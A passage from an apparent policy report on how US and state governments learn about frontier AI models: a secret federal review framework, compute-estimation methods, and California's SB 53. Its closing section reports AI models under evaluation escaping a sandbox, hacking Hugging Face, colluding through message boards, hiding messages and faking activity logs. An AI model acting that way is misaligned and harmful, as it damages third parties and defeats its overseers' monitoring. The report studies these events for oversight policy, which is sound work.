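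This exemption makes some sense. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers were never likely to join a voluntary American review. CAISI can still test these models once the weights are published. But a government that waits until then will learn what a model can do at about the same time as everyone else. A review before release would be most useful for open models, because developers can't withdraw them.

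The secrecy may also keep some companies away. Semafor reported worry in the industry that firms outside the August briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Open-source developers had largely missed that briefing. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework's publication in September. The big companies that have read the rules can plan releases around them, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that have not.

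The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders still lacked, including which models it covers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The framework appears to remain secret as of December.

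### Is it a licence?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. He says the government sets standards that models must meet and decides who gets early access to models and when companies may release them. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a licence and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But every developer saw what happened to Anthropic, so a request from the White House now carries an implicit threat.

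The administration responds that testing is voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". It is right about what the order says. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, agrees that the framework gives the government no statutory power to force companies to hand over models. An executive order can create new duties or penalties only by using powers that Congress has already granted.

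The GPT-5.6 release is Conner's best evidence. OpenAI wanted an open launch, the government objected, and the company waited 12 days. It is less clear that OpenAI waited out of fear. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI's own decision to delay Astra in August also fits the White House's account better than Conner's.

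A company that needs a licence breaks the law by going ahead without one. OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the request over GPT-5.6, so "licensing" overstates what the law requires. But calling the arrangement "voluntary" understates the pressure on OpenAI. It knew that if it ignored the request, Commerce might issue an order with an hour or two's notice, so in practice the choice was probably not very free.

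A company that fears a sudden shutdown may brief officials early and in detail to avoid one, or it may tell them less. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can trigger enforcement. It wants CAISI to keep evaluating models, and the export-control bureau to impose restrictions only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. It also thinks the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. That is hard to achieve while officials rely on companies to tell them voluntarily that a model exists.

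### America first, then Britain

Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Their sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Much of the other coverage repeats Politico, so the claim depends on three unnamed people, though they include an official from each government.

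The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The American official told Politico that the office made the request because the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and because the developers were American companies. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

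Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had released its new Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations and had not given it to AISI. It said it was working with the government to reach partners abroad as quickly as possible. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access. Britain had no law to compel access, and it could do little about a decision that an American company had made at the US government's request.

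The policy may have lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed it and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The next day the Straits Times published a Reuters story about the reversal, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but Reuters got no immediate comment from the companies or Trump's representatives. The reversal is therefore less well sourced than the original request. On 13 October Conner still considered it an open question whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

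If the Telegraph was right, AISI's access depends on the companies' goodwill, as it did at the start. AISI now also knows that Washington can ask the companies to withhold a model.

### Who ends up knowing

Within the federal government, knowledge is moving towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help run CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October, citing The Information, that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November the centre had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Cairncross's office has a say in which models the NSA designates as covered, helps run the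 civilian testers, and reportedly made the request about Britain.

This could improve coordination. The executive branch probably knows more about unreleased models than it did in 2024, when only two companies had agreements. But if the same few people receive the test results and negotiate with the companies, nobody else can easily tell whether they acted on the results. ABC News reported concerns about the centre's independence.

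Congress is not guaranteed information about any of this. Section 3 does not require reports to Congress, and several senators have had to write to the administration to ask for basic facts about the framework. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring a written finding for any emergency order against a widely used model. The finding would go to the relevant committees within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days without new evidence. Under this proposal, the committees would at least have seen the case against Fable 5 while the model was still offline.

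Section 3 of the order gives the states no role in reviewing models. The order mentions them elsewhere as recipients of cybersecurity help, which may include access to covered models.

De Mooy suggests publishing yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer, and they would let outsiders see whether the 30-day limit holds in practice. Currently, the public learns of a review mainly when a company mentions one or an official talks to a reporter.

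The administration has been more open about a separate set of promises. On 29 September six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", whose four points include independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the White House published deadlines for the commitment. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the published deadlines is for giving an audit to Congress, the states or the public.

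## What can be worked out without being told

Officials can learn something about a company's training even if the company tells them nothing. Training a frontier model requires chips, buildings and electricity, which all leave traces. Chip makers report sales to investors, builders apply for permits, and satellites photograph the sites. Epoch AI, an independent non-profit research institute, uses these traces to publish estimates that many others rely on. Stanford HAI, for example, takes the list of notable models in its AI Index from Epoch AI's database.

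### Two ways to calculate training compute

If a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it processes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are needed to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. If the model processes the data several times, the tokens are counted each time. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP).

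This formula fits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so analysts count only those, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains.

Analysts who lack these numbers can start from the hardware instead:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. It is usually 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI prefers to count parameters and tokens when it can, since the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation.

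Suppose an analyst sees a building that could hold 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. The table gives two runs that could happen there.

| | Whole building, long run | Half the building, short run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Operations per second per chip | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 20% |
| Duration | 100 days | 60 days |
| Training compute | about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

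An outsider who sees only the building cannot tell whether the run is above or below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A utilisation of 20% is low, but even at 40% the shorter run would come to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is too close to the threshold for the estimate to be conclusive.

The speed of the chips is also uncertain because it depends on the precision of the numbers they process. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers and half as many with more precise 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that most frontier runs probably use 8-bit numbers, but a photograph cannot confirm this for any particular run.

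Epoch AI gives an error range for each estimate. When a developer has reported the main facts, Epoch is 90% confident that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of its estimate. The range widens to a factor of 10 when Epoch has to make more assumptions, and to a factor of 31 when it has to guess most of the inputs. Its example of the widest range is GPT-4, for which it had only second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

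### What developers still publish

The parameter formula is becoming useless for the leading American models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training run.

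Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked whether 62 important models released up to 12 August 2026 had a public compute figure, either from the developer or from an outside estimate. Nineteen of the 27 closed models had none, including every closed model released in 2026. The sample did not include every model, but it suggests that outside estimates have stopped keeping up with the models governments most want to know about.

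All 35 open-weight systems in the sample did have a compute figure, even though open developers also rarely state their compute in full. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, examined 41 releases with downloadable weights and found that developers fully reported the compute used in final training for only two. Developers did report the amount of training data for 37, and anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. Outsiders can therefore estimate the compute from the product of the two.

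Analysts can estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. They then find the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and take the median. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times the true figure.

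The method has also become less reliable. Developers keep getting better results from the same compute, so curves fitted to older models overestimate the compute behind newer ones. Epoch AI does not use the method for "reasoning" models, which compute for longer before they answer and now include most leading models.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. It estimated that Claude Opus 4 used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is clearly above the European threshold but could be on either side of 10^26.

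The largest training runs are clearly above 10^26 FLOP, even without precise estimates. An undated overview from Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably several times larger. It is harder to tell whether smaller models from leading companies, or the best models from companies just behind them, are above 10^26.

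### From power and chips to companies

Outsiders can also estimate how much computing capacity a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers and measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, reporting 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

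Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into chips by assuming that OpenAI bought a mix similar to what Nvidia was selling at the time. The result is 1.74 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. As a check, the report divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by the going rental price of chips, which gives 1.64 million. The two methods use different inputs and agree closely, so the estimate is probably sound.

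The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main source for its capacity is a memo to investors from its rival OpenAI, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses.

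Satellite images also show where the chips are. Rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and a lot of cooling equipment together distinguish large AI data centres from warehouses. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an analyst can count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they remove, and infer the power use and then the number of chips. For one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

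American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. The permit application may give the size of the generators, the number of buildings planned and the owner. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources on power, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

Analysts can misread the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres are also hard to assess, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

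As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its survey covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. A government could buy more information. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells its data-centre model to companies but does not publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

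The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100 equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the whole site training one model would pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold in about a day, and 1% of it would take a little over three months. Officials who know the size of such a site can therefore infer that its users could cross the threshold, but almost nothing about whether they did.

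### What the estimates leave out

A photograph cannot show whether chips are training a model or serving users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between serving users and R&D, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute. Epoch AI attributes only roughly $500 million of that, or 10%, to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating data and other research. Companies rarely disclose this split, so nobody can be confident that the 10% figure applies at other companies.

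Having more chips does not guarantee a bigger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than its predecessor, because OpenAI chose to do more post-training on a smaller model. Someone extrapolating from OpenAI's data centres would have guessed that GPT-5 took more. The amount of post-training remains uncertain even though the model is on sale.

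Outside estimates also miss most of what concerns governments about a model. The benchmark method does not work for a model that a company keeps to itself, because analysts can compare scores only after somebody has access to it. In August, officials could not have learned from counting chips or cooling fans that OpenAI's tests had raised the possibility of critical hacking abilities in Astra. Such evidence also cannot identify the customers in a limited release or show that someone has copied the weights.

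Even the developer's identity can be uncertain. Epoch AI notes that AI companies often keep their rental deals secret, so a complete analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it.

### What governments can add

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit insiders and use better satellites, so they may learn things that no public source contains. But American agencies face strict legal limits on spying on American companies, which train most of the leading models. Intelligence gathering is therefore better suited to learning about developers abroad. Outsiders cannot judge how well it works, because the results are secret.

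Cloud companies could tell officials who is using a site. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The cloud company knows who the customer is, how many chips it has booked and for how long. It may not know what the customer is computing, but a booking of 50,000 chips for three months narrows the possibilities.

The US government has tried to collect some of this information about foreigners. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on the revoked 2023 executive order, but the identity checks kept their legal basis because they came from an order President Trump had signed in January 2021. Commerce had not issued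 a final rule by the end of 2025.

A final rule along these lines would do little to reveal who trains frontier models in the United States. It would cover only foreign customers, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI train largely on hardware owned by their corporate groups, so a check on cloud customers would miss them even if it covered American customers.

Export licensing gives officials a record of who is buying controlled chips and where the chips are supposed to go, but it cannot ensure that they stay there. The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. One method is to send a chip a signal from a computer in a known place and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.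 The bill would also make exporters report chips that turn up in the wrong place.

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the government apply export controls to remote use of chips. Neither bill had become law by the end of that month. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

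### How far this helps with Chinese developers

Outsiders can estimate training compute more easily for Chinese developers than for American ones. Many Chinese companies publish their weights and say how much data they used, so analysts can apply the parameter formula. Stanford HAI cautions that recent comparisons of American and Chinese training compute are uncertain because the American developers do not report theirs. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, also disclosed their research computing costs when they prepared to go public, which let Epoch AI compare those costs with the compute used for their published models.

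This openness may not last. Islam and Zaman scored DeepSeek's releases on 24 criteria for what they disclose about pre-training. The first three releases they examined each met six, and the next three met five, four and three. Some Chinese companies also keep their best models closed.

The hardware is harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, about a twentieth of the capacity of Colossus 2. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could pass 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, even if using 16-bit numbers halved its speed. The satellite evidence shows that a frontier-scale training run is possible there, but not which developer might be doing one.

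Analysts can also estimate how many chips China makes. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Huawei can get little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. These estimates give officials a rough ceiling on what Chinese developers can do with Chinese chips.

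The ceiling does not cover foreign chips. Tom's Hardware reports that regulators require Chinese customers to use Nvidia's H200 chips only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. A company that obeys both rules has little reason to buy H200s, but it can still rent other Nvidia chips in a third country, where a satellite image of the data centre would not show who the tenant was.

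How a model was trained can remain unclear even after its release, as with DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that it had optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that Huawei chips had done some of the training. But Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage of training. If the chips were used for pre-training, Chinese chips can already support the most demanding part of the work, but if they were used only for later refinement, DeepSeek may still have depended on foreign chips for the rest.

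## What US law compels

A compulsory reporting rule can reveal information that satellite images and chip counts cannot, such as the results of a developer's own tests. The US federal government had such a rule for less than 15 months and has not replaced it with another. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a company to tell the government that it is training a frontier model or to share its test results. California has required some of this information since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

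### The federal duty of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. The order used this term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

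Companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order therefore covered the first three of a government's four questions. It covered only half of the fourth, because companies had to report who held the weights but not who could use the model.

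The legal power for the rule came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to find out whether American industry can supply the national defence. The Commerce Department argued that arms makers would build these models into their equipment, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing them and how reliable and secure the models were. This was an indirect basis for a rule about AI safety, but it let the administration act without Congress.

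Commerce did collect some information. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which would later order the Fable 5 shutdown, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The bureau confirmed this in a Federal Register notice (2024). The notice mentions companies that completed the survey but does not give their names, the number of replies or any findings. The Act forbids the government to publish the answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of the information.

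In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the survey regular. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The same duty would apply to anyone acquiring a cluster that could do more than 10^20 operations a second. About 50,000 H100 chips working with 8-bit numbers could reach that rate, and at full rated speed they would pass 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

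The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the paperwork would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time. From this paperwork, the government would have learned about large training runs before they began.

The proposal was not yet final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because the duty came from an executive order, a new executive order could end it immediately.

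### Who California's law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a statute, so a new governor cannot cancel it. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly addresses Caputo's worry that compute thresholds miss what happens after pre-training.

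A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. If it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, according to the full text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, however, describes the law as applying to the large developers.

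The law's fines apply only to large developers, however. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident and face no civil penalty under SB 53.

Developers also do not have to tell the state that they have crossed the compute threshold. When a large company enters the field, it must publish a safety framework, which reveals that it has at least begun training. After that, it can start more training runs without telling anyone. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers they cover. Outsiders can check a company's revenue fairly easily, but its training compute is often hard to verify.

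### What companies have to publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it will respond. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The framework must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use.

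Companies write their own frameworks, but the law requires them to follow them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. SB 53 allows these gaps because it lists topics for frameworks to cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them.

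Companies can also weaken their promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the same index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped commitments to pause development near certain danger levels. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Officials can therefore see the change and the company's reasons for it, but cannot use this law to stop it.

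Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, before or when they deploy it. Every report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains all this is enough, so companies that already published good cards had little new to write. But a large developer can now be fined for leaving these items out, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

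"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when the company shares it mainly for development or evaluation. A limited release to selected customers therefore normally counts. A company that gives a model to cybersecurity firms may be able to argue that the firms are evaluating it rather than using it.

The report does not have to state the training compute, the number of chips, the data, the date training started or the names of customers. Companies may also redact parts of the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

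### What goes to the state in confidence

California sends the confidential reports to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs an online portal for them. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the portal takes incident reports from developers and the public, and summaries of risk from internal use.

The summaries are the law's most unusual feature because they can cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. A quarterly summary can arrive too late, after the public already has the model. OpenAI, for example, released Astra less than four weeks after finding that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

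The law doesn't say what an assessment must include. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if only an assessment triggers a report, a company has a reason to assess its models less rigorously or not at all. SB 53 reduces this danger a little by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess internal use, and to do what they describe.

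A company must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use.

Few incidents qualify. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

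1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

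If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft. That makes its rule on reporting theft a poor fit for a government that wants to know who holds the weights.

Employees can fill some of these gaps. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give whoever files a report monthly updates. But only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Other employees, such as engineers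 outside the safety team, must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That law protects reports of legal violations, so it does not help much when a danger breaks no law.

A large developer that breaks the law's publishing or reporting rules, or its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. For the smallest company in this category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

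| Duty under SB 53 | Who gets the information | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | How the company will test for danger and respond |
| Transparency report | The public | What a released model can do and what safety tests found |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services | What the company thinks its internal models could do |
| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | What went wrong, usually after serious harm |
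| Whistleblower protection | Attorney General, federal authorities or managers | Potentially any of the four questions, if an employee comes forward |

None of these duties directly answers the first question, who is training a model and with what resources. They provide only a little information on the fourth question, such as the general restrictions on a model's use.

### The first year in California

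Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework or system card, but compliance with the law's confidential requirements is harder to check. The state has apparently published no count of the reports it has received, and all of them are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information about incidents. The law does not require a similar report on the internal-use summaries.

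Even senior legislators seem to lack this information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, had predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

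The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". It is unclear whether the Attorney General took up the complaint. Before SB 53, the same accusation could have harmed only OpenAI's reputation, because nothing obliged the company to keep the promises in its framework.

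*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while empowering government bodies to verify what they say. That description is generous, since the law provides for no routine audits or inspections. But the report treats much of the verification as work still to do. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state must also decide which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort through incident reports. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

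### A hack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was the law's hardest test so far. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software for the sandbox. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, might hold the answers to the test.

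OpenAI's models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July and got into Hugging Face's servers, according to an account that the Assembly's background paper quotes. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena's July analysis shows how he could reach that view. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. They doubted that the models had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. They also thought it would be hard to show that catastrophic risk had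 materially increased.

SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets that part of the definition.

The evidence of deception has grown stronger since. In August OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, Fortune (2026) reported. Late that month the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like subverting a developer's monitoring. The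 state could still conclude that the incident did not show enough catastrophic risk, but Snow gave his answer before the investigation came out.

The investigation also left out things the state might want to know. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Arnold and Llerena list questions that remained open in July, including how hard the sandbox was to escape and how OpenAI detected the breach. SB 53's short incident report would not have required answers to most of them.

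Companies run huge numbers of tests, so a narrow definition could keep an emergency agency from being overwhelmed by reports of models behaving oddly. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But a four-line report takes little effort to write, and this rule left out an attack by unreleased software on another company. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or exposes a security failure. They would keep the stricter tests for more burdensome disclosures.

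Officials have since turned to older legal powers. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the hack. Alabama's Attorney General, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI over its safeguards in late August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Alabama is not among the three states with a frontier AI law, so states can evidently demand information after an incident without one. But they must first know about the incident, and in this case Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced it themselves. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

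The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, and Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face hack. On the first day of the new session in December 2026, California lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself.

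### New York and Illinois

Two other states have modelled laws on California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as enacted, and finds that all three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet require anything as of December 2026.

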